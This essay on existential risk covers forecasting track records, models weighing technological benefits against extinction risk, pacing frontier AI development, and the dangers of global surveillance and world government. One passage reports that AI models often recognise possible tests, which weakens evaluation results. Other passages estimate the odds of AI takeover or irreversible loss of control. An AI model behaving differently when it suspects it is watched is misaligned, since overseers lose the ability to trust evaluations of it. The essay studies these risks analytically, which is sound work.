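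Two later tests of forecasting come from artificial intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened the 2009 panel that wanted to reassure the public. The panel doubted radical outcomes, including an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. The researchers who answered the 2012 survey were less dismissive, but their median estimate was still only a 50% chance that machines would master most human professions by 2050.

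By late 2026, AI had advanced much faster than either group had led people to expect. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could eventually be seen as the start of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Brockman has a commercial interest in saying so, but METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, gives his claim some support.

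Neither forecast has been proven wrong. Machines still cannot do most human professions, many of which involve physical work, and 2050 is 24 years away. But the survey's median now looks too late, and the survey drew so few replies that it may not have represented the field. The panel gave no date or probability, so nobody can score its forecast. Its advice to reassure the public now looks mistaken, since AI companies write policies for the self-accelerating research that the panel considered far-fetched.

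Experts also overestimate new technology. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a human can do. Joy's twenty-year estimate for molecular assemblers was also too optimistic. People remember Rutherford's mistake partly because it was so large, and the finding that forecasters err equally in both directions is better evidence than any collection of anecdotes.

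### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to forecast threats to human survival was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biology, and the others were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on questions about the near future. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with people from their own group, and later in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

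The two groups disagreed widely, as Karger and colleagues (2023) reported in *Forecasting existential risks*. The median estimates for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists may be too pessimistic, because people who already fear a technology are more likely to specialise in its dangers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years,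 and their skill may not extend to forecasts for the end of the century.

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate on these short-term questions. Both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, and specialists 8.6 percent. Across that result and the results on three standard tests of AI models, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and specialists 24.6 percent.

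Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and specialists were further off. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median specialist 600,000. Green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, cost more than either group predicted, and specialists had predicted the lower price. In these examples, specialists generally expected faster change than superforecasters did, so their forecasts were more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow.

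The AI results are still some evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, to the extent that those estimates depended on expecting slow progress. They are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be, because all four questions concerned the pace of the same technology. A person can also expect rapid progress without expecting it to be fatal. Across all participants, the organisers found no meaningful correlation between the accuracy of short-term forecasts and beliefs about long-term risk.

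Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The organisers point out that many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules. The result is discouraging for early warning but not decisive, because a rule that always predicts no change will be right in every year except the one with the catastrophe. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. More questions will be settled in 2030.

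### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Researchers often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 1 percent will score 0.01², or 0.0001, and the specialists' 6 percent will score 0.06², or 0.0036. If humanity dies out by then, the specialists' forecast will have been better, but nobody will be alive to score it. Any scores that people can calculate will therefore favor the lowest estimate, even if the risk was high.

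Survival would also be very weak evidence that the lower estimate was correct. It has a 99 percent chance if the superforecasters are right and a 94 percent chance if the specialists are, so it would shift the odds between them by a factor of only

0.99/0.94 ≈ 1.05

At that rate, and if the risk stayed constant, shifting the odds by a factor of 20 would take about 4,500 years of survival.

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recognised in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting contests are poorly suited to questions about extinction, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the real outcome are hard to find. As one substitute, the organisers rewarded people on distant questions for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought, but it measures agreement, and the whole group could be wrong.

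Another approach is to find near-term events that would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who strongly disagreed about that risk. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would shift their estimates most. They expected even one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about matters that are unlikely to be settled by 2030. This limits what triggers can achieve, since people who agree on a test result may still disagree about how much danger it represents.

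### What the record implies for unprecedented threats

Reviews of technology forecasts are most useful for judging when a known kind of capability will arrive. They suggest that dates more than ten years away deserve little trust, and that forecasters are much better at naming directions of research. At least 72 of the 81 military predictions pointed to fields that were still advancing in 2018. Monitors should therefore watch for progress towards a dangerous capability instead of relying on a predicted year. For AI, they can also test what a model can already do. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models often identify their situation as a possible test, which makes the results weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

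The European study is relevant to dangers that work in familiar ways, such as poisoning or infection. None of its four false alarms concerned a technology that might have ended civilization, and two concerned natural diseases. Its main lesson for larger threats is that mistaken precautions do limited damage when regulators lift them once the evidence changes, as happened in most of these cases. A permanent worldwide ban would not allow that correction, so the damage from a mistaken one would not be limited in this way.

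For threats without precedent, the most informative cases are those in which experts offered reassurance, because their reasons can be compared. Rutherford had reason to say that no known method would release useful energy from atoms, but this was no longer reassuring once somebody thought of another method, and he could not have known how soon that would happen. The physicists who reviewed particle colliders relied on a long natural record of similar collisions, which no new laboratory idea would change. Few reassurances about engineered organisms or advanced AI are based on comparable evidence, so most are closer to Rutherford's.

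## Weighing the benefits of a technology against a risk of extinction

No forecast or safety review can eliminate the risk from a powerful new technology, so somebody has to decide how much risk its benefits justify. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, compares the decision to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is penniless and ill might accept, because the money could pay for a cure and they have fewer years to lose. A "great downside dilemma" is a choice of this kind for all of civilization, about a technology that will greatly improve the human condition if it works but may destroy civilization if it fails.

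### Baum's four cases

Baum's oldest case is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Germany had already surrendered, and the American government hoped that the bomb would end the war with Japan without an invasion. Physicists thought the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but their 1946 report still called further work on the subject "highly desirable".

Baum's other historical case, which is still unresolved, is a message that astronomers sent in 1974 from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico towards a star cluster 25,000 light years away. Nobody knows whether anyone is there or whether they would help or harm humanity, and a reply could not arrive for about 50,000 years. Baum later worked on a risk analysis for Lone Signal, a project that sent messages to nearer stars and helped pay for the study. The analysis found no significant added risk, because the transmissions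 were no stronger than the radio and television signals that already leak into space. Like the cosmic ray argument for particle colliders, it compares a new risk with an existing one.

Baum asks what could interrupt geoengineering that relies on spraying cooling particles, and so let the suppressed warming return abruptly. The particles fall out of the atmosphere within about five to ten years, so someone must keep replacing them. Responsible governments would have every reason to continue, but a war or pandemic might prevent them. Baum calls the result a "double catastrophe" because the sudden warming would strike people already weakened by the first disaster. He cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1 and 1 percent a year, which implies a chance of between 18 and 87 percent over 200 years of spraying.

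Without geoengineering, some warming scenarios would at times make much of the Earth's land too hot and humid for people to cool themselves by sweating. Baum thinks civilization could plausibly survive this heat but not an abrupt return of the warming if geoengineering stopped. If so, he argues, people should refuse geoengineering however painful the warming becomes. This conclusion is too strong, because he also says that extreme warming could make it difficult to keep civilization intact. He is more convincing when he says that nobody yet has a good answer, that the decision can wait, and that research should continue. Cutting emissions helps with or without geoengineering, because it reduces both the warming and the potential rebound.

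For artificial intelligence, Baum imagines a machine with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of doubling the human population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population is the same with or without the machine. If the chance of success rises to 51 percent, using the machine raises the expected population by 2 percent. Ten such gambles in a row would raise it by about 22 percent but leave humanity roughly one chance in 840 of surviving. Anyone who finds that unacceptable cannot judge such gambles by expected population alone.

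Baum also asks what people should do if the machine has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60 percent chance of dying out without it. If only survival matters, they should launch it. A cautious rule such as maximin does not help them choose, since extinction is the worst case either way. The answer depends on how dangerous the world would be without the machine, so Baum suggests that reducing poverty and pollution could also reduce AI risk, by making people less likely to launch a dangerous machine out of desperation.

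### The price of insurance

The Future of Humanity Institute estimated that insurance against technological catastrophe is worth at least $200 billion a year. This estimate depends on the value of future output, the assumption that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of it, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe, all of which are open to question.

The value of future output depends heavily on the discount rate, which the institute set at 3 percent. A rate of 1 percent would raise the value of insurance to $700 billion a year, while a rate of 5 percent would lower it to $140 billion. The institute also assumed no economic growth. Steady growth of 2 percent a year would have the same effect as cutting the discount rate from 3 to 1 percent.

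The loss of 10 percent is far too low for extinction, which would destroy all future output and raise the figure to over $2 trillion a year. But it may be too high for many global catastrophes. The world economy recovered from the Spanish flu, for example, which killed tens of millions of people. The conference participants whose estimate was used for the yearly chance may not have had in mind disasters large enough to destroy a tenth of all future value. Spreading their estimate evenly over the century also ignores the possibility that most of the danger comes late, from technologies that do not exist yet.

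"Insurance" is slightly misleading here, because nobody could collect on a policy after extinction. The $200 billion is the expected loss, so it is what people should pay to remove the risk completely. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $20 billion a year. The estimate is a fair argument for spending more on safety, but it can't be used to decide whether to go ahead with the technology, because it leaves out the benefits that people might lose by restricting it.

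### Counting everyone who might live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could exist if humanity settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. On that basis, every second of delay in settling it means the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

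Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology. Suppose that a successful future would last a billion years. A ten-year delay would lose at most ten of those years. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point would gain an average of 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion. So it would be worth waiting up to 10 million years to reduce the risk of failure by one percentage point.

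The argument assumes that people count equally no matter when they live. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a trillionth of its full value, so the distant future hardly matters. Most philosophers reject discounting people's welfare merely because they live later. The argument also supports delaying a technology only if the delay makes the future safer.

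Bostrom recognized that the answer changes on a "person-affecting" view, which holds that people have obligations mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, it is no loss if possible people never exist. Extinction would still take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each person alive, which Bostrom puts on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. If new technology might let some people now alive live vastly longer, they have a reason to want it before they die of old age.

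### Counting consumption and longer lives

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that people use it, with a fixed chance of killing everyone each year. One more year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk

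Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, based on estimates of what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. The left side is the second number divided by the first, or about 6. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, the right side is 10 and people should use the AI for a while. If the risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5 and they should stop immediately. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to distinguish 1 percent from 2 percent.

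How long people should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, without limit. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption, which takes 40 years of AI and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. At γ = 2, consumption has to rise only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

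In Jones's fuller model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk that would be worth taking, assuming growth of 2 percent a year without AI.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

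The acceptable risk falls sharply between the first row and the second because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, if people's welfare today is 6, the ceiling is 7. Even unlimited wealth could add only one unit, and risking 6 to gain 1 makes sense only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 7, or about 14 percent. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people closer to the ceiling even without AI. In Jones's example, this halves the advantage of AI and lowers the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

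This ceiling does not apply to longer lives. Extinction takes away years of life and a cure for cancer adds them, so the two are in the same units. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and people did not discount the future at all, a risk of up to 50 percent would be worth taking even if consumption never rose. For people who care about the distant future, and so use a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length. If AI halves death rates, it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation benefits too.

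The high figures depend on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would reject this, and if extinction is worse, the acceptable risk is lower. The model also assumes, rather than predicts, that life expectancy will double. It is more useful for identifying why people disagree about how much risk to accept. People who expect AI mainly to make them richer should accept very little extinction risk, unless they think extra wealth stays nearly as valuable to them as they get richer. People who expect it to cure ageing can reasonably accept much more.

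Jones's model also implies that the poor have more reason to gamble than the rich, because extra consumption matters most to people who have little. Baum makes the same point with the example of Russian roulette.

### Counting the people alive today

Bostrom argued in 2003 for safety over speed. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out what the person-affecting view implies for AI. It compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Going without superintelligence is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

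He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about one person in 1,400 would die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes, and the average remaining life would be 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a risk *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

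The 97 percent figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life 1,200 years from now as much as a year in the next few decades. With a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years are worth about 18, which lowers the limit on acceptable risk to about 44 percent. Bostrom also models people who value extra years less the longer they live, but he uses a mild version of this preference, which would lower the original limit only to about 93 percent.

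A more practical choice is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. The table shows the best delay in Bostrom's model when people do not discount the future.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
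| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying an AI launch by a year reduces the risk from AI, but about 2.5 percent of people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. It also gives each person a 2.5 percent chance of dying before a launch that has roughly an 80 percent chance of succeeding, which is a loss of about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best delay is short. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year of delay lowers it by 5 points and the loss is little more than 1 point, so a long delay is worthwhile.

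Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He adds that a pause could backfire, for example by coming too early and discrediting later warnings, or by driving the work to less careful developers.

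The same calculation gives different results for different people, because the old and the sick gain more from speed than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait. People would also lose much less by waiting if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that this would happen within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense.

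Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and does not offer the paper as his overall verdict, but his result depends on that omission. Most people care about their grandchildren and about whether humanity continues, and anyone who gives these concerns substantial weight can accept only a risk much lower than 97 percent. Bostrom's paper does establish that delay leads to deaths, and any argument for a long pause has to account for those deaths.

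### Adopting a technology slowly

Jones's main model and Bostrom's simplest one treat adoption as a single decision. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that spreads from sector to sector while society learns how dangerous it is. It finds that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. The reason is related to the option value of waiting. If the technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors may be unable to give it up, so it is better to find out while few sectors depend on it.

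Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster productivity growth in a technology may be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the damage it could do is large and rises with its productivity. A more capable system can do more harm if someone misuses it or loses control of it, and sectors that have already adopted it would suffer the larger loss. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because other people bear part of the damage. The paper's example is AI-written disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Applying one rule to every sector helps but generally is not the best policy, since sectors differ in how much harm they could do.

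The case for going slowly weakens if people learn about harm mainly by using the technology. In the economist Joshua Gans's (2024) analysis, this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption. As an example of a drawback of legal caution, he notes that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent when American companies faced a possible extension of product liability for them. Learning by use helps with an extinction risk only if smaller harms appear first.

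### If every century is equally dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he makes a simple assumption: every century has the same risk of extinction, *r*, and every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. The chance of surviving the first *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

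*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose that people remove this century's risk completely but change nothing afterwards. They are sure of this century's *v*, and from then on they face the same prospects as before, worth *V*. The new total is

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*

The gain is the difference between the two totals:

*v*/*r* − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*

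Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth exactly one century of human life, regardless of the size of the risk or the length of the future. If the risk is 20 percent per century, removing this century's share raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 5*v*, and if it is 1 percent, from 99*v* to 100*v*. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but if later centuries are as dangerous as this one, humanity will probably not last long enough to have a vast future.

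One century of life for everyone is still worth a great deal, and could easily justify more spending on safety. But it does not outweigh every other concern, as the gain calculated in *Astronomical Waste* seems to. That calculation is about the total risk that humanity will ever fail, whereas a vaccine programme or an AI treaty may reduce the risk for only a few decades. Thorstad also considers a future that improves. If successive centuries are worth *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, the gain rises to *v*/*r*, which now shrinks as the risk grows, from 100*v* at a risk of 1 percent to 5*v* at 20 percent.

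The usual reply is that the risk will fall. Suppose it is 20 percent this century and only 0.1 percent in each later one. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is then worth about 1,000*v*, so removing the 20 percent risk is worth 200*v*. Leopold Aschenbrenner described such a "time of perils" in a 2020 paper that Jones summarizes. Humanity may now be advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend heavily on protection. If richer societies spend more on safety, the danger may pass. The risk might also fall if people build space settlements that could survive the loss of the Earth, or if AI helps to prevent wars and pandemics.

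The reply works only if the risk falls soon and stays low. If the 20 percent risk lasted for another twenty centuries before dropping to 0.1 percent, eliminating this century's risk would be worth only about 3*v*, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety. The reasons for expecting a lasting fall are all uncertain. Settlements on Mars might not escape a hostile superintelligence, for example, and wealth also pays for new weapons. But even a 10 percent chance that the optimistic version is right would make the expected gain about 20*v*. Thorstad's argument refutes the idea that a long possible future is enough by itself to make reducing risk astronomically valuable, and anyone who relies on that value has to explain why humanity will become much safer.

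### Tiny chances of vast losses

If the future could hold 10²³ people at a time, a project with a one in a trillion chance of securing it would be worth 100 billion lives in expectation, more than twelve times the number of people now alive. Someone who chose by expected lives alone would have to prefer that project to one certain to save every child who would otherwise die of malaria. Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with an unarmed mugger who promises the philosopher Pascal an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can raise the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

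One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But any threshold is arbitrary, and people can divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below it. Airlines, for example, would be wrong to ignore the tiny chance of an accident on each flight, because there are tens of millions of flights a year. Another response is to put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be, as Jones's model does for consumption. No promised benefit can then be large enough to outweigh every alternative. But near the ceiling, saving a billion more lives counts for almost nothing.

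In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three faults. It may rank a tiny chance of something enormous above any sure benefit. It may rank avoiding a tiny increase in risk above an enormous gain. Or it may rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

The objection is strong against speculative projects but much weaker against concern about extinction in general. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is not tiny, and people buy insurance against smaller risks. However, a particular measure may have only a tiny chance of preventing the disaster, even when the risk itself is not tiny. Governments can usually change a risk more than a single donor can, so the objection applies less to their decisions. Estimates of one in a trillion also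 deserve little trust because, as in the collider reviews, the argument behind them may be wrong.

### Protective technologies first

The trade-off becomes less severe if technologies can be developed in a safer order. In 2002, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. In biology, for instance, governments could hold back experiments that make viruses more contagious while funding better vaccines, air filters and early detection. People would give up fewer benefits than under a general slowdown, and the dangerous knowledge would do less harm if it emerged.

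Some technologies hardly pose a dilemma. Baum names sustainable design, nuclear fusion and space settlement, though he does not think space settlement deserves investment yet. Cheap fusion power would reduce both climate change and the temptation to try geoengineering. It could help someone make material for nuclear weapons, but Baum expects this risk to be lower than with existing reactors.

The approach also requires less precise forecasts than a ban with a fixed date, because it mainly depends on the order in which technologies arrive. It works badly when the same research is both protective and dangerous. In the mousepox experiment, for example, scientists looking for a way to control mouse plagues accidentally made the virus deadlier. Similarly, a method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and so more profitable to build. Someone has to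 judge whether the protective or the dangerous effect is larger, and the people best qualified to do so often have a stake in the answer.

### Pacing advanced AI

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is the most detailed attempt to quantify this trade-off for AI. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. A regulator wants to promise both a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay, so that a rival does not overtake the company.

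Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges that at full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent probability that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The group also thinks that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

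Under the policy Gan examines, the company spends that year putting all its computing power into safety research and makes no progress on capabilities. It then follows the original 18-month path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30. The probability of catastrophe under this policy is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

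The 8 percent figure is cautious within the model because it assumes safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario. At the main scenario's rate, the policy leaves a 2 percent risk. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan derives the rate from another AI Futures Project judgment, that a system of independent risk assessments would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. He treats that system as if it were a 12-month pause, which implies each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. He calls this equivalence an assumption and says his numbers are not estimates.

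If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. If it produces nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because the world spends longer with each risky model. In one version, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The 8 percent figure also requires that lessons from early models still protect people from later ones. If half of those lessons become useless as models improve, the same policy may exceed the promised limit.

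The starting figure of 75 percent is high compared with other estimates. Gan mentions one group of forecasters who put the probability of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), covers a milder policy in which the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and delays no capability. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received in those 18 months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk. This is differential technological development inside a single company. It removes less risk than a year's pause, but customers lose less service and rivals gain no extra time.

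On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

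At Gan's assumed rate, three more days of ordinary safety research would remove less than 1 percent of later risk. The delay could achieve more if Anthropic gives safety research the computing power that training would have used. In Gan's scenario, a company that moves all its capability computing to safety learns about twice as fast as usual during the pause.

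## The dangers that monitoring and oversight create

Anthropic could delay its own training run without asking anyone. But stopping a developer who refuses to wait takes inspectors, police or an international authority, and any of these can abuse its power. The problem is worst for weapons that almost anybody could make, because a government could prevent their use only by watching everyone.

### The High-tech Panopticon

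Bostrom illustrates that kind of watching with an imaginary system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after a type of prison in which one guard can see every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use such a system.

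He writes that the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 percent of its economic output if the price falls to about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the falling price of cameras and computing may soon make the system affordable, but he does not calculate when.

The harm to people's freedom is probably a bigger obstacle to monitoring everyone than money is. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 8 million false alarms daily. At ten minutes each, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour days could check them all. The average person would face a false alarm about once every three years. Bostrom lists several harms to freedom, including despots who become safe from rebellion and citizens who stop saying anything unusual because everything is on record. He also predicts that after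 the loss of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters in the world, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Bostrom claims that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis. He says that other considerations might outweigh it, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He suggests that anyone who wanted to act might start with narrower measures, such as better tracking of materials in biology. Critics nevertheless often describe the Panopticon as his plan. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) calls it his "preferred solution". Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treated it as a one-size-fits-all antidote,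 and a reader corrected him in the comments.

It is easy to misread Bostrom as advocating mass surveillance. His summary for policymakers states that a general defence against black balls would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and his paper says very little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. He also goes beyond neutral description when he discusses timing. Because a surveillance system would take years to build but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, one option he raises is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

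He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could use to impose totalitarian rule. To reduce the danger, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system operates and showing officials only the information they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but a government strong enough to seize such a system could probably remove its safeguards too.

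The Panopticon is meant to address dangers from individuals and small groups, so it would also leave other dangers uncovered. Bostrom doubts that it would prevent wars between states and thinks it might make them worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their own people. He argues that the world would also need an authority that could impose its decisions on any state to deal with arms races.

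### Permanent dictatorship

A world authority could cause an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines it, by becoming a permanent dictatorship. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this possibility in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he offered, as guesswork, a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

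In a 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter, Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, China relaxed after Mao, and Hitler lost a war. Caplan worries that such endings depend on conditions that may disappear. Medicine might keep a dictator alive much longer, and a world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours for its subjects to envy. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that unhappy subjects would have nowhere to go.

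Caplan also estimates how the chance of lasting world totalitarianism depends on the number of independent countries. He puts it at 0.1 percent if that number does not fall and 25 percent if it falls to one. He therefore warns that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes may bring about a worse one.

Whether a world government would be worth its risks depends heavily on these guesses, as a rough calculation shows. Ord estimates the risk from unforeseen human-made causes at 1 in 30 per century, which adds up to about 29 percent over a thousand years if it stays constant. Suppose that a world government raised the risk of permanent dictatorship from 5 to 25 percent, and that such a dictatorship would be as bad as extinction. The government would then have to prevent about 70 percent of the unforeseen disasters to break even. If the dictatorship were counted as half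 as bad as extinction, it would have to prevent about 35 percent.

The historical evidence for Caplan's numbers is thin, because nobody has ever governed the whole world. North Korea's government has survived for 78 years and two changes of leader, which shows that totalitarian rule can outlast its founder, but 78 years is far short of a thousand. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem somewhat below the organisation's top priorities because a regime would need to succeed at several unlikely steps, starting with dominating much of the world. Caplan has shown that a dictatorship might become permanent and that removing every rival state would make this more likely, but his 5 percent estimate deserves no more trust than Ord's 1 in 30.

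### Whether repression creates destroyers

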